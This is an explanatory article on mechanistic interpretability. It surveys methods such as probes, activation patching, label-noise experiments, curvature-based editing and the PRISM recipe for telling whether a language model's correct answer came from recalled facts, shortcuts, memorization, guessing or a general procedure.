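# How to find out which internal mechanism produced a correct answer in a language model

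## Why a correct answer does not show how it was produced

A language model is a program that continues a prompt by computing how likely each possible next piece of text is. People mostly judge chatbots, which run on these models, by whether their answers are right, but a right answer does not show how the network produced it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, have developed methods for finding this out. The work is hard because one network can often reach the same answer in several ways.

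A language model correctly completes the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to distinguish three ways a model can reach a correct answer. The model may have stored the fact in training. It may have stored nothing about Lindgren and relied on the Swedish sound of her name. Or it may have had little to go on and guessed a country because one had to follow "born in". The answer is the same in all three cases, so it does not show how the model produced it. Of 1,209 facts that earlier research had counted as known to the model GPT-2 XL, Saynova and colleagues flagged 510 as likely to rest on cues such as how a name sounds.

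Asking a model how it reached an answer does not settle the matter, because its explanation is also predicted text and can be fluent but wrong. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, computed 36 + 59. They found a kind of lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, working alongside features that calculate. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts that the model explained its answer as digit-by-digit addition with carrying and did not mention the lookup.

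### From prompt to next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The transformer then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The activations of any part of the network are the numbers that part computes while processing a given prompt.

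Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its output back in, so the stream at any point is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

The layers alternate between two kinds. An attention layer consists of many attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones. Each head computes how well the current position matches each position up to that point, and copies more from the stronger matches. In the Lindgren prompt, anything the network has computed about the name must be moved this way to the word "in", where the network predicts the answer. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It combines the information that has arrived there and adds associated information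 from its weights, the numbers fixed in training. For example, once "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" have been brought together at one position, an MLP layer can add "in San Francisco" (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). Most stored facts seem to be in the MLP layers, though attention heads supply some too.

After the last layer, the network uses the final vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the program picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. For a longer answer, the program appends the token to the text and runs the network again.

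If one leaves out a rescaling step, the logit for "Sweden" is

$$z_{\text{Sweden}} = u_{\text{Sweden}} \cdot \Big(e + \sum_{\ell} (a_\ell + m_\ell)\Big)$$

where $e$ is the starting vector at the last position, $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the attention and MLP layers at depth $\ell$ added to it, and $u_{\text{Sweden}}$ is the vector that scores the token "Sweden". Multiplied out, this is a sum of separate contributions, and a sum does not determine its terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one model a stored fact contributes 4 to the logit and the sound of the name contributes 1, while in another model the shares are 0 and 5. Both arrive at 5. Even a complete list of the terms would not finish the job, because each layer computes its contribution from what earlier layers wrote, and the layer that adds most to "Sweden" at the end may only be passing on something that another layer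 worked out.

One of the two basic tools for looking inside a model is the probe, a small classifier trained to read information, such as a person's nationality, from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing the letters of a word into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond does not use it.

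Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher saves the activation while the model processes one prompt and puts it in the corresponding place while the model processes another. If an activation from "The capital of France is" changes the answer to "The capital of Germany is" from Berlin to Paris, it carries information that can steer the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that such a result holds only for prompts like the ones in the test.

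### Stored answers, shortcuts and general procedures

A mechanism is a chain of causes inside the network that leads from the prompt to the answer. A memorizing mechanism gives the right answer only for items in the training data or near copies of them. A generalizing mechanism works out the answer by a method that also succeeds on unseen items of the same kind.

Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a very small transformer on addition modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 makes 126, which wraps round to 13. A network can output 13 because it has memorized that sum. It can also calculate the answer by turning both numbers into angles, adding the angles and finding where on the circle they end, which is what this network eventually did. The two mechanisms give the same output on pairs of numbers from the training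 examples, and different outputs only on pairs that the researchers held back.

A shortcut is a surface cue that happens to point to the right answer, as a Swedish-sounding name does. Unlike a stored answer, it also works for people who never appeared in the training text, since most people with Swedish names do come from Sweden. But it fails when the cue is misleading, as with a Lindgren from Minnesota. The cue can also be in the wording around the name. Saynova and colleagues give the example of completing "Adam Doe was born in" with "London", which can happen because "was born in" and "London" occur together so often in training text, regardless of who Adam Doe is. With a guess, by contrast, nothing in the network strongly favors the right answer. The probabilities are spread over many countries, and the most probable one, or the one sampled, happens to be correct.

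The best mechanism for producing an answer depends on the question. Nobody can derive Lindgren's birthplace from principles, so the model should recall it as a stored fact, and researchers need to rule out the shortcut. For a sum or a proof, they also need to rule out a stored answer.

Several mechanisms can also contribute to the same answer. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Beckmann and Queloz report two pathways in a Claude model. One responds to "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of several sports, including football. The other responds to the name, raises the score of basketball and lowers those of the alternatives. Memorizing and generalizing mechanisms can even share parts. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), the parts that generalize appeared to be a subset of those that memorize. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) tests whether a network's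 neurons can be divided between memorizing and generalizing.

### Having a competence and using it

Three questions about a model are easy to confuse. The first is whether it has a general competence, such as the ability to add any two numbers. The second is how often it uses that competence on problems where it applies. The third is whether it used that competence to produce a particular answer.

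Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the distinction with two students, one who lacks the competence but passes by cheating, and one who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. A third student matters more for explaining a single answer. This student could have solved the problem but copied the solution anyway, so the answer is correct and the student is competent, but the competence did not produce the answer.

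Most writing on evaluation concerns general competence and reasonably warns against inferring much from one result. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a single pass or failure does not settle whether a model has a capacity. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) adds that even a robust capacity may not show itself in a given instance, for example because other processes in the network interfere. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) goes furthest, defining a capability as a regularity across many similar test items. This definition is workable, but it means that even a well-supported finding about a capability is not a finding about any single item.

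Asking the same question many times helps rule out lucky guesses, but not shortcuts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts questions by $P_\theta(q)$, the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ answers question $q$ correctly. Where this probability reaches a threshold $\delta$, the paper credits the model with a stable capability and with the internal features that the question requires. But a model that relies on the sound of names may well answer "Sweden" for Lindgren a hundred times out of a hundred, and so reach the threshold without that capability. Outputs alone therefore cannot show how often a model's correct answers come from a competence.

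Even when a model is known to have a competence, a single correct answer does not show that the competence produced it. Beckmann and Queloz cite research on syllogisms that found a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections, that processes the logical form of an argument correctly. Other mechanisms in the same network respond to whether the statements are plausible, and these can override the circuit. The model accepts "All apples are edible fruits. All edible fruits are fruits. All apples are fruits" more readily than an equally valid argument which concludes that some apples are institutions. When the model correctly says yes to the argument about fruit, the circuit could have produced that answer. But the conclusion is also plainly true, and the mechanisms that respond to plausibility might have produced the same yes even if the argument had been invalid.

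Knowing how often a model uses a general method gives only a probability that it used that method for a particular answer. If the model used it for 90 of every 100 sums it got right, someone who knew nothing else about one of those sums should put the chance at 90 percent. That figure would be a poor guide for 2 + 2, because that sum is all over the web and the model is far more likely to have stored its answer than the answer for two random six-digit numbers. It is safer to infer from an answer produced by a general method that the model has such a method, though it may rarely use it.

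### Who needs to know

A company picking a model for a million routine queries can choose by how often each model is right. An evaluator who cites success on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, as evidence of scientific reasoning also needs to know how the model solved those problems. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) classed between 8.2 and 44.1 percent of the answers credited as correct, depending on the model, as invalid because the model gave no valid derivation and had instead searched numerically, tried out options, guessed, or started from a candidate answer and checked it. Checking for a valid derivation can still miss a model that has stored the answer and writes a clean derivation around it. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that solutions to programming problems from the contest site Codeforces had leaked into GPT-4's training data, and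 that the model did much worse on problems whose solutions had not leaked.

For a user who relies on a single answer, how the model produced it matters mainly because the user often cannot check it. A birthplace that the model has stored deserves more trust than one it inferred from a surname. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with seven or eight billion parameters and found flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69 percent of the correct final answers, depending on the model. Because the models are small, these percentages do not carry over to the strongest current systems, and the scores again concern the written steps rather than the internal mechanism.

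Philosophers who ask whether a model knows something also need to know how it produced its answer. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) compares five philosophical definitions of knowledge, several of which exclude lucky guesses. For Crispin Sartwell, a guess is not a belief, because a belief belongs to a system of related beliefs. For Robert Nozick, a guess lacks justification. Linda Zagzebski requires that the truth be reached through an act that aims at it, not by accident. Fierro and colleagues suggest that applying Zagzebski's condition to a model would require distinguishing mechanisms of recall from mechanisms of guessing. Theories of credit, which separate success through ability from success through luck, depend on the same information.

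It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work. Rewording the question, or replacing Lindgren with an invented Swedish name, takes minutes and requires only the model's output. If the model still answers "Sweden" for the invented name, a Swedish-sounding name can be enough to produce that answer, although a stored fact may also have contributed in Lindgren's case. The next step is to search the training text, which can show whether the fact was there to memorize, and to use statistical methods to estimate how much the answer depended on particular documents. This requires access to the training text, which many developers keep private. Probes, patching and other methods that examine the inside of the network require its weights and a lot of labor, and they go faster when earlier tests have reduced the candidates to two or three. A conclusion has to wait for all of these tests,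 because a sentence in the training text may have played no part in the answer, and a mechanism found by patching may have a duplicate elsewhere in the network that would have produced the same answer without it.

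## Networks that memorize and generalize at the same time

Researchers usually have no independent record of how a language model produced an answer, so they cannot check whether their method has found the right mechanism. To create cases they can check, they train small networks on a task with an exact rule, such as addition, and replace some of the answers in the training data with wrong ones. A network can reproduce these wrong answers only by memorizing them, but it needs the rule to solve problems outside the training data. A network that does both well contains a memorizing and a generalizing mechanism, and the researchers know which one each kind of answer requires.

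Machine-learning researchers call the planted errors label noise. They often use arithmetic tasks because these leave little room for shortcuts. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* points out that in realistic tasks, shortcuts can succeed on unseen examples too.

It may seem odd that a network can store exceptions without spoiling the rule. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, worked out mathematically when this is possible. Each training item in their model is a random vector $x$ of $d$ numbers with a label $y$ of +1 or −1. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label follows the rule

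$$y = \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{w_\star \cdot x}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $w_\star$ is a fixed vector that the learner never sees. With probability $\varepsilon$ the label is a coin toss, and nothing in the data marks it as one. The learner labels an item by comparing it with all the training items, using a measure of similarity such as

$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2$$

Here $\rho$ is about 1 when an item is compared with itself and close to 0 for two different items, while $\mu_1$ and $\mu_\star$ set the weights of the two terms. The $\rho$ term lets the learner apply the rule, because many slight similarities to other items add up to a prediction. The $\rho^2$ term is almost zero unless the learner sees the same item again, so it can store one item's label with little effect on the others. A learner with only the $\rho$ term had to trade memorization against generalization.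 With a suitable mix of the two terms, the learner reproduced the coin tosses almost perfectly and still predicted new items well.

### A memory built on the rule

In *Reason to Rote*, Du and colleagues studied what a transformer computes when it outputs a memorized wrong answer. They trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 additions of numbers between 1000 and 4999, and gave 5 percent of them a wrong answer. For example, 3012 + 2473 is 5485, but it was labeled 7143. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the correct digit in the same place, so the network could not produce any of those digits by adding correctly. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and also correctly answered nearly all of the 10,000 held-out additions.

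The network learned to add before it memorized the errors. By step 4,000 of training, it gave the correct result for almost all the corrupted additions, although the training data contained only wrong answers to them. After about step 5,000, it began to give the memorized wrong answers instead. Other networks learn in the opposite order. In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples and starts to generalize much later. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described this pattern.

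Once the network has memorized 7143, it might skip the addition when given that problem, or it might add as usual and then overwrite the result. To find out which, Du and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the network's own final scoring step to the residual stream after each layer to show which token the network would output if it stopped there. For the first digit of corrupted additions, the correct digit scored highest after layer 2 in about 50 percent of cases, and the memorized digit in about 10 percent, roughly what guessing would give. After layer 3, the memorized digit scored highest in almost all cases and the correct digit in almost none.

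So in at least half the cases, the network computed the correct first digit and then replaced it. The other half is harder to interpret, because the logit lens can miss a result represented in another form. Finding the digit also doesn't show that the network used it, as with a probe.

Du and colleagues used a second task to test whether memory uses such intermediate results, with questions like "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training text said that Drew mentors Adam and has a crush on Helen. The general method has to find Drew first and then Helen, while a memorized answer to the whole question does not need Drew. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on the training questions, again giving 5 percent of them a wrong name as the answer.

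To remove the information about the person in the middle, they then trained probes to read that person's name from the residual stream, deleted the directions the probes relied on, and repeated this until the probes were right less than 10 percent of the time. When they put the altered activations back, the network assigned much less probability to the correct answers to unseen questions, as expected. The probability of the memorized wrong names fell by less, but still substantially, especially when the researchers made the change at layer 2. So the network partly relied on a correct intermediate step to recall wrong names, even though it could have recalled them without that step. This fits the finding that the generalizing circuit seemed to lie inside the memorizing one.

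The addition network seems to have recalled a wrong answer from many partial cues, including digits that hardly matter for the first digit of the sum, rather than from a single entry in a table. Switching off the attention heads that read the thousands digits badly damaged addition and damaged memory less. Switching off the heads that read the hundreds digits damaged memory by a similar amount but barely affected addition.

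Du and colleagues also traced the change in single neurons, the units that make up an MLP layer. The network had memorized the wrong answer 6108 for 3536 + 4028, whose correct sum is 7564. One neuron was normally very active when the sum was between 2000 and 4000 or between 7000 and 9000. It kept this pattern after memorization, but for this one problem its activation fell from 2.07 to 0.18, so it contributed less to the correct answer. When the researchers restored the MLP neurons' activations from before memorization, most of the memorized answers disappeared and the network still added unseen numbers correctly.

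These networks calculated their answers, and their memory consisted of many small corrections to the calculation, so their answers can't be divided into calculated and memorized ones. It is less certain whether large language models store exceptions in the same way, since these networks were small and had learned nothing else.

### Separating the rule from the errors

Memory and rule may be impossible to separate if they share so many parts, though an earlier experiment had suggested that separating them was easy. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on addition modulo 97 and corrupted 35 percent of the training answers. The network learned both the errors and the rule.

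The researchers could tell the neurons apart because they knew what the rule looks like in the weights. For numbers $a$ and $b$, a network that has learned modular addition gives each candidate answer $c$ a score of approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{p}\,\omega_k\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

where $p$ is the modulus, $N$ the number of neurons and $\omega_k$ the frequency of neuron $k$. If $c$ is the correct answer, every cosine equals 1 and the contributions add up. For any other $c$ they largely cancel. The weights of a neuron that serves the rule therefore form a regular wave, while those of a neuron that stores errors look irregular.

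Doshi and colleagues scored every neuron by how far a single frequency dominated its weights, and found two clearly different groups, regular neurons with a dominant frequency and irregular neurons without one. When they removed the irregular neurons first, the network lost the memorized errors and went on solving new problems. It kept the errors but could no longer solve new problems when they removed the regular neurons first. In this network, one could tell which mechanism a neuron belonged to.

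Liu and Lu made the problem harder in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*. They used addition modulo 113, corrupted up to 80 percent of the training answers, and mainly studied ReLU neurons, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. With that many errors, the network's answers to new problems were mostly poor, so its outputs alone would have suggested that it had not learned to add.

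Liu and Lu split the weights of each neuron instead of sorting neurons. A neuron in their network has three sets of weights, one for each of the two input numbers and one for the possible answers. They found the strongest frequency in the weights for the answers and kept only that frequency in all three sets. The resulting network solved new problems almost perfectly, even when 80 percent of the training answers had been wrong. A second network, built from what they had removed, still produced most of the memorized errors and did poorly on new problems. The original network had therefore learned the rule, but the memorized errors masked it.

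Sorting whole neurons improved the answers to new problems much less than splitting the weights did. Liu and Lu ranked the neurons by regularity, as Doshi and colleagues had done, and by the largest contribution each could make to the output. Keeping only the top-ranked neurons helped mainly when the training data contained few errors.

Liu and Lu found that a single neuron's weights contained both a regular wave that served the rule and an irregular remainder that served memory. In wide networks, the neurons that worked best on new problems did not overlap with the smallest group that could reproduce the errors. But when Liu and Lu kept only the best neurons and then split their weights, they recovered less of the rule than when they split the weights of the whole network, so the discarded neurons must have carried part of the rule too. Labeling each neuron as serving either memory or the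 rule would therefore misdescribe this network, even if removing some of the neurons had the expected effect.

The method depends on knowing the form of the solution in advance. Mathematicians have worked out which waves solve modular addition, but nobody has an equivalent for recalling a birthplace or judging an argument. Even in arithmetic, the method separated memorization from generalization less completely in a transformer. When Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, accuracy on new problems rose from 76.8 to 87.8 percent, and the share of memorized errors that the network reproduced fell from 100 to 36.8 percent.

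### Circuits that compete during training

Experiments on in-context learning, the ability to use information in the prompt without changing the weights, have found mechanisms that are more separate. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, gave a one-layer transformer prompts with 100 labeled items, followed by one of those items without its label. The network could copy the label from the prompt. It could also recall the label from training, because every training prompt drew its items from the same set of $K$ items.

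On an ordinary training prompt, copying and recall give the same label. To tell them apart, the researchers removed the information one mechanism needs, rather than planting errors. Only copying can label a brand-new item, and only recall can label a familiar item whose label is missing from the prompt. The network recalled when $K$ was far below about 10,000 and copied when $K$ was far above it. Near that number, networks that differed only in their random starting weights could end up doing either.

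Nguyen and Reddy explain this with a simplified model in which an MLP recalls, attention copies, and their scores add up:

$$P(\text{label} = +1) = \sigma(z_{\text{MLP}} + z_{\text{ATT}})$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. The two parts do not exchange any information, but they affect each other's training, because both learn from the errors that remain. Early in training, the copying mechanism grows according to

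$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w\, e^{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is how sharply attention picks out the matching item, $w$ is how much the copied label counts, $N$ is the number of items in the prompt and $c_2$ is a number between 0 and 1. The competition comes in through $c_1$, the average probability that the MLP alone still gives to the wrong label. As the MLP memorizes more, $c_1$ shrinks and copying develops more slowly. If the MLP memorizes nearly everything first, copying never develops. So on this account the network ends up with whichever mechanism it learns fast enough, and it need not run out of room for memories before it generalizes.

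In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the circuits for memorizing and generalizing in a two-layer transformer. They trained it on sequences from a fixed set of random processes, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The network can estimate these probabilities from the sequence in the prompt, which works for any process of this kind, or it can recognize which training process produced the sequence and recall its probabilities. They replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average and found a different circuit for each strategy. The more accurate versions of both strategies began with the same step, in which the first attention layer passes on the preceding state. With a medium number of processes, the network first estimated the probabilities, then switched to recall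 with more training.

This experiment also shows that "memorizing" depends on what counts as an unseen item. The recall circuit memorizes in the sense that it fails on new processes, but it does generalize to new sequences from familiar processes.

The mechanisms may be easier to separate here than in arithmetic, because copying takes the answer from the prompt while recall takes it from the weights. In the addition experiments, memorization and the rule both have to start from the same two numbers.

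### Looking for the division in pretrained models

A pretrained language model is trained on too much text for anyone to know which of its answers require memory. The most certain examples of memorization are long passages that it reproduces word for word. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) collected such passages for OLMo-2, a model whose training text is public, and looked for the weights that produce them in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*.

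One way to separate memorization from general abilities is to measure curvature, which is how sharply a model's prediction errors grow when its weights change slightly in a given direction. Changing the weights in a direction that many texts depend on raises errors on almost all texts, so the average curvature is high. A direction used only to recite one passage matters a great deal for that passage but hardly at all for others, so its average curvature is low. Removing the low-curvature directions should therefore remove memorized passages and spare general abilities.

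Merullo and colleagues first tried this on an image classifier that they had trained with random labels for 10 percent of the images, so they knew which labels it had to memorize. Removing low-curvature directions cut the share of these labels that the classifier reproduced from 81.6 to 3.5 percent. The share of these images that it classified correctly rose from 10.5 to 66.5 percent, because the general mechanism usually determined the answer once the memorized label was gone.

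Editing three of the 32 MLP layers in the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model reduced exact recitation of memorized training passages from 99.9 to 3.4 percent. The edit impaired other abilities to very different degrees.

| Type of task | Score after the edit, relative to the original model |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from stored facts | 74–86% |
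| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The arithmetic result in the fourth row has two possible explanations, and Merullo and colleagues leave both open. The model may have memorized its arithmetic, or exact calculation may depend on precise directions that few texts use, which would also have low average curvature. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly arrived at 80 and 160 sheep, but then added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 220. This error fits either explanation. The method also describes abilities across many texts, not how the model produced any one answer.

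In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied memorization in Pythia, a family of models with public training data. They looked at passages for which a model, given 32 tokens, reproduces the next 32. Much of this memorization happened early in training, at about the time the models were learning basic grammar. It involved many layers, the lower ones most, but was easy to disrupt. In the model with one billion parameters, setting 0.002% of the parameters to zero stopped all the recitation in the sample, with little effect on other text. In models up to that size, switching off one attention head could do the same.

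The passages may have been stored outside that head. If recitation has to pass through the head, removing it would stop recitation wherever the text is stored. Eichin and colleagues also limit their findings to word-for-word memory and leave open whether those findings apply to wrong labels.

Developers could try to keep memorized content separate from the start of training. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, describes a training method called Memorization Sinks that gives each sequence its own set of neurons for memorized content. This makes the content easier to remove, but the method doesn't help with a model already trained in the usual way.

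### When memory and rule agree

Experiments with planted errors make it possible to distinguish memory from rule because the two give different answers. When an answer is correct, both would give the same one. Suppose the training data had correctly listed 3012 + 2473 as 5485. The logit lens might then show a 5 after both layer 2 and layer 3. The network may have calculated the 5 and left it unchanged, or a memory of the same sum may have added to the score for 5. With the wrong label, the memory was detectable because it changed the 5 to a 7.

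The model of Farné and colleagues contains the same ambiguity. Half of its coin-toss labels happen to agree with the rule, so only a share $\varepsilon/2$ of all labels contradicts it. The researchers count every coin-toss label as a fact to memorize, but a learner that knows only the rule would get half of them right without memorizing anything.

When two mechanisms in a pretrained model give the same answer, the model can switch between them without its accuracy changing. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo3-32B at different points in its training. One of their prompts gives 8 − 7, 1 + 1 and 192 − 189 with the answers 1, 2 and 3, and then asks for 68 − 60. A model that continues the series answers 4, and one that calculates answers 8. On prompts of this type, the model scored 81 percent after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 percent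 after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ten ordinary test sets stayed steady throughout training. If the last problem had been 68 − 64, both methods would have given 4, and the score would not have shown the switch.

Researchers can partly get around this by using planted errors to find where a network keeps its memories, removing those parts, and checking whether it still gives the correct answers. When Doshi and colleagues removed the irregular neurons, the network still correctly answered the training problems that had correct labels. When they removed the regular ones, it began to get those problems wrong, so the correct answers seem to have depended mainly on the rule. Liu and Lu's transformer also kept 98.1 percent of its correct training answers after filtering. The filtered network could therefore produce these answers without most of its memorized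 errors, but memory may still have contributed to them before the filtering.

The approach also assumes that a network stores correct answers in the same places as wrong ones, which may be false. A wrong label keeps causing a large error while the network follows the rule, so training pushes the network to memorize it. There is little pressure to memorize correct labels, because they cause almost no error once the rule works. By Nguyen and Reddy's reasoning, whether the network also memorizes correct answers then depends largely on which mechanism it learned first. The addition network of Du and colleagues learned the rule early and may have stored few of the correct sums. A language model may have stored 2 + 2 = 4 before it could add, and may still hold that answer alongside the general method. We can learn little about such a sum from experiments with rare, planted errors.

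## Testing how the answer changes when the question is reworded or altered

Researchers can change a question so that the candidate mechanisms would produce different answers. This works even on a model that is already trained, where they cannot plant errors. If the model is only guessing "Sweden" when it completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in", its answer will often change when the prompt is reworded. Replacing her name with an invented Swedish one tests whether the model uses the shortcut of inferring the country from a Swedish-sounding name.

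Saynova and colleagues combined such tests into a recipe called PRISM (Precise Identification of Scenarios for Model behavior). They built it for GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, which are far weaker than current models. The steps still apply to any model whose most likely next tokens are visible to the user.

### Sorting answers with PRISM

PRISM first requires that the model is completing a fact, which means the model's prediction must be of the right type. If the fact is a birthplace, for example, the prediction must be a place, so "the" does not count.

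Saynova and colleagues measured the next criterion, confidence, by rewording the question. They used seven kinds of fact, including place of birth and field of work, with at least five wordings of each, such as "was born in", "is originally from" and "originates from". They counted an answer as confident if it was among the model's three most likely next tokens for at least five wordings, and as a guess if it appeared there for only one. For example, Joseph Clay came from Philadelphia, but GPT-2 XL named Ohio for one wording only, so that answer counts as a guess.

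The last criterion is that the answer does not depend on a surface cue, and PRISM tests this with three filters. The first checks whether the answer repeats part of the name, as when GPT-2 XL completed "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell". The second gives the model the name followed by "is a common name in the following country:" and flags the answer if it is among the ten most likely continuations. The third replaces the name with "He" or "She". If the answer still ranks in the top ten, the rest of the prompt alone may be enough to produce it.

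Because the filters miss some cues, the researchers also estimated whether the model had memorized the fact. They considered this likely if the subject's Wikipedia page had more than 1,000 views, based on 2019 figures. They also invented subjects to get facts that no model could have memorized.

| Class | What PRISM requires | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Generic language modeling | The continuation is not a fact | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" |
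| Guesswork | A little-known subject, and an answer that appears for only one wording | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" |
| Heuristics recall (a shortcut) | An invented subject, a confident answer, and one type of cue | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" |
| Exact fact recall | A well-known subject, a confident and correct answer, and no cue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

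Lindgren would probably fit none of these classes. She is well known, which suggests recall, but the name filter would also flag her name, and PRISM drops such cases. Saynova and colleagues designed PRISM to collect clear examples of each class, and it leaves many answers unclassified. For explaining a single answer, the separate tests are more useful than the classes.

The researchers looked for cues in 1,209 supposedly known facts from CounterFact, a dataset that earlier studies had used to find out how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Of the 510 facts they flagged, 335 had a cue in the wording, 155 in the name and 20 in both. They judged 365 facts, about half of them also flagged, too obscure for the model to have memorized. That left 478 facts, about 40 percent, that the model had probably recalled. Some of these may still be guesses, because CounterFact has only one wording per fact and so can't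 be used to test the model's confidence.

Even when a filter flags an example, the model may have used a stored fact. The filters also miss some cues. GPT-2 XL confidently answered that Nina Schopenhauer, an invented person, worked in philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer, and no filter flagged this.

### Whether the classes differ inside the network

PRISM sorts answers by behavior, which leaves open whether the network also processes the classes differently. Saynova and colleagues tested this with causal tracing, which scrambles the subject of the prompt and then restores the original activations one location at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. For recalled facts, the most important activations were in the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. Guesses depended more on late layers at the end of the prompt. For shortcuts, no single location stood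 out.

Earlier researchers had found the middle-layer pattern by averaging over correct answers and took it to show how models complete facts. Saynova and colleagues then averaged over 330 recalled facts, 340 answers produced by shortcuts and 330 guesses. The same recall pattern appeared, although 67 percent of the examples were not recall. An average over many correct answers can therefore show a mechanism that most of them did not use.

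The researchers also trained a small classifier to identify an answer's class from its causal-tracing results. It was right 72 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25 percent by chance. This is good evidence that the classes differ inside the network, but the classifier is too unreliable to determine the class of a single answer. Of 250 recalled facts in GPT-2 XL, it mistook 52 for shortcuts.

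The classifier's accuracy also does not show that it could distinguish recall from a shortcut for the same famous person, as a case like Lindgren's requires. All the shortcut examples were about invented subjects and all the recall examples were about well-known ones, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

### Invented names and fame in newer models

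An invented name differs from a real one in several ways at once, and a better test changes them separately. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, ran such a test on three commercial models with the names of 995 public figures. They matched each figure with up to four other names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed from the real name by a single edit, and an unrelated name that fit the figure's region and gender. They put each name into the same short text and asked the models to label the person's occupation, age, country and gender using only what the text said.

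When one text mentioned only that Sheryl Crow enjoyed walking and grew vegetables, GPT-5.6 Luna labeled her occupation as entertainment. This is true of the singer, but the text doesn't support it. When the text gave no occupation, the model supplied the remembered one for 17.0 percent of the public figures, about 1 percent of the near misses, and none of the unrelated names or people who shared only a first name or surname. A cue in one half of the name therefore cannot explain these answers, and the model must have used something it had learned about the person. However, all three models often inferred gender from the name, for both public figures and unknown people.

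The same set of names would help only partly with Lindgren, since most people with that surname come from Sweden. Asking for the town where she was born would help more, because a Swedish name makes Sweden a likely answer but does not point to Vimmerby. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) uses this principle to measure how well known someone is. It asks 36 models about the person and counts only specific, correct facts that could not be guessed from the question.

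Such a measure is better than a fixed number of page views, because the number that suits one model may not suit another. According to *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), the quality of recall follows an S-shaped curve of the form

$$\text{recall} \approx \sigma(a + b\log N + c\log f)$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in the model, $f$ is how often the topic occurs in the training data, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. A larger model can reach the same quality of recall for a rarer topic. The cutoff of 1,000 views that suited GPT-2 XL would therefore wrongly class many facts as unknown to a current model. The curve accounted for about 60 percent of the variation among 16 models in recalling scholarly references, so it is only a rough guide for any one fact.

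Invented names need checking too. In Wang and Song's study, the models identified 5 to 20 percent of the unrelated names as those of specific real people. Some of these names may belong to real people, since the researchers excluded only the names of notable people. Either way, it is unsafe to assume that a model treats a made-up name as unknown.

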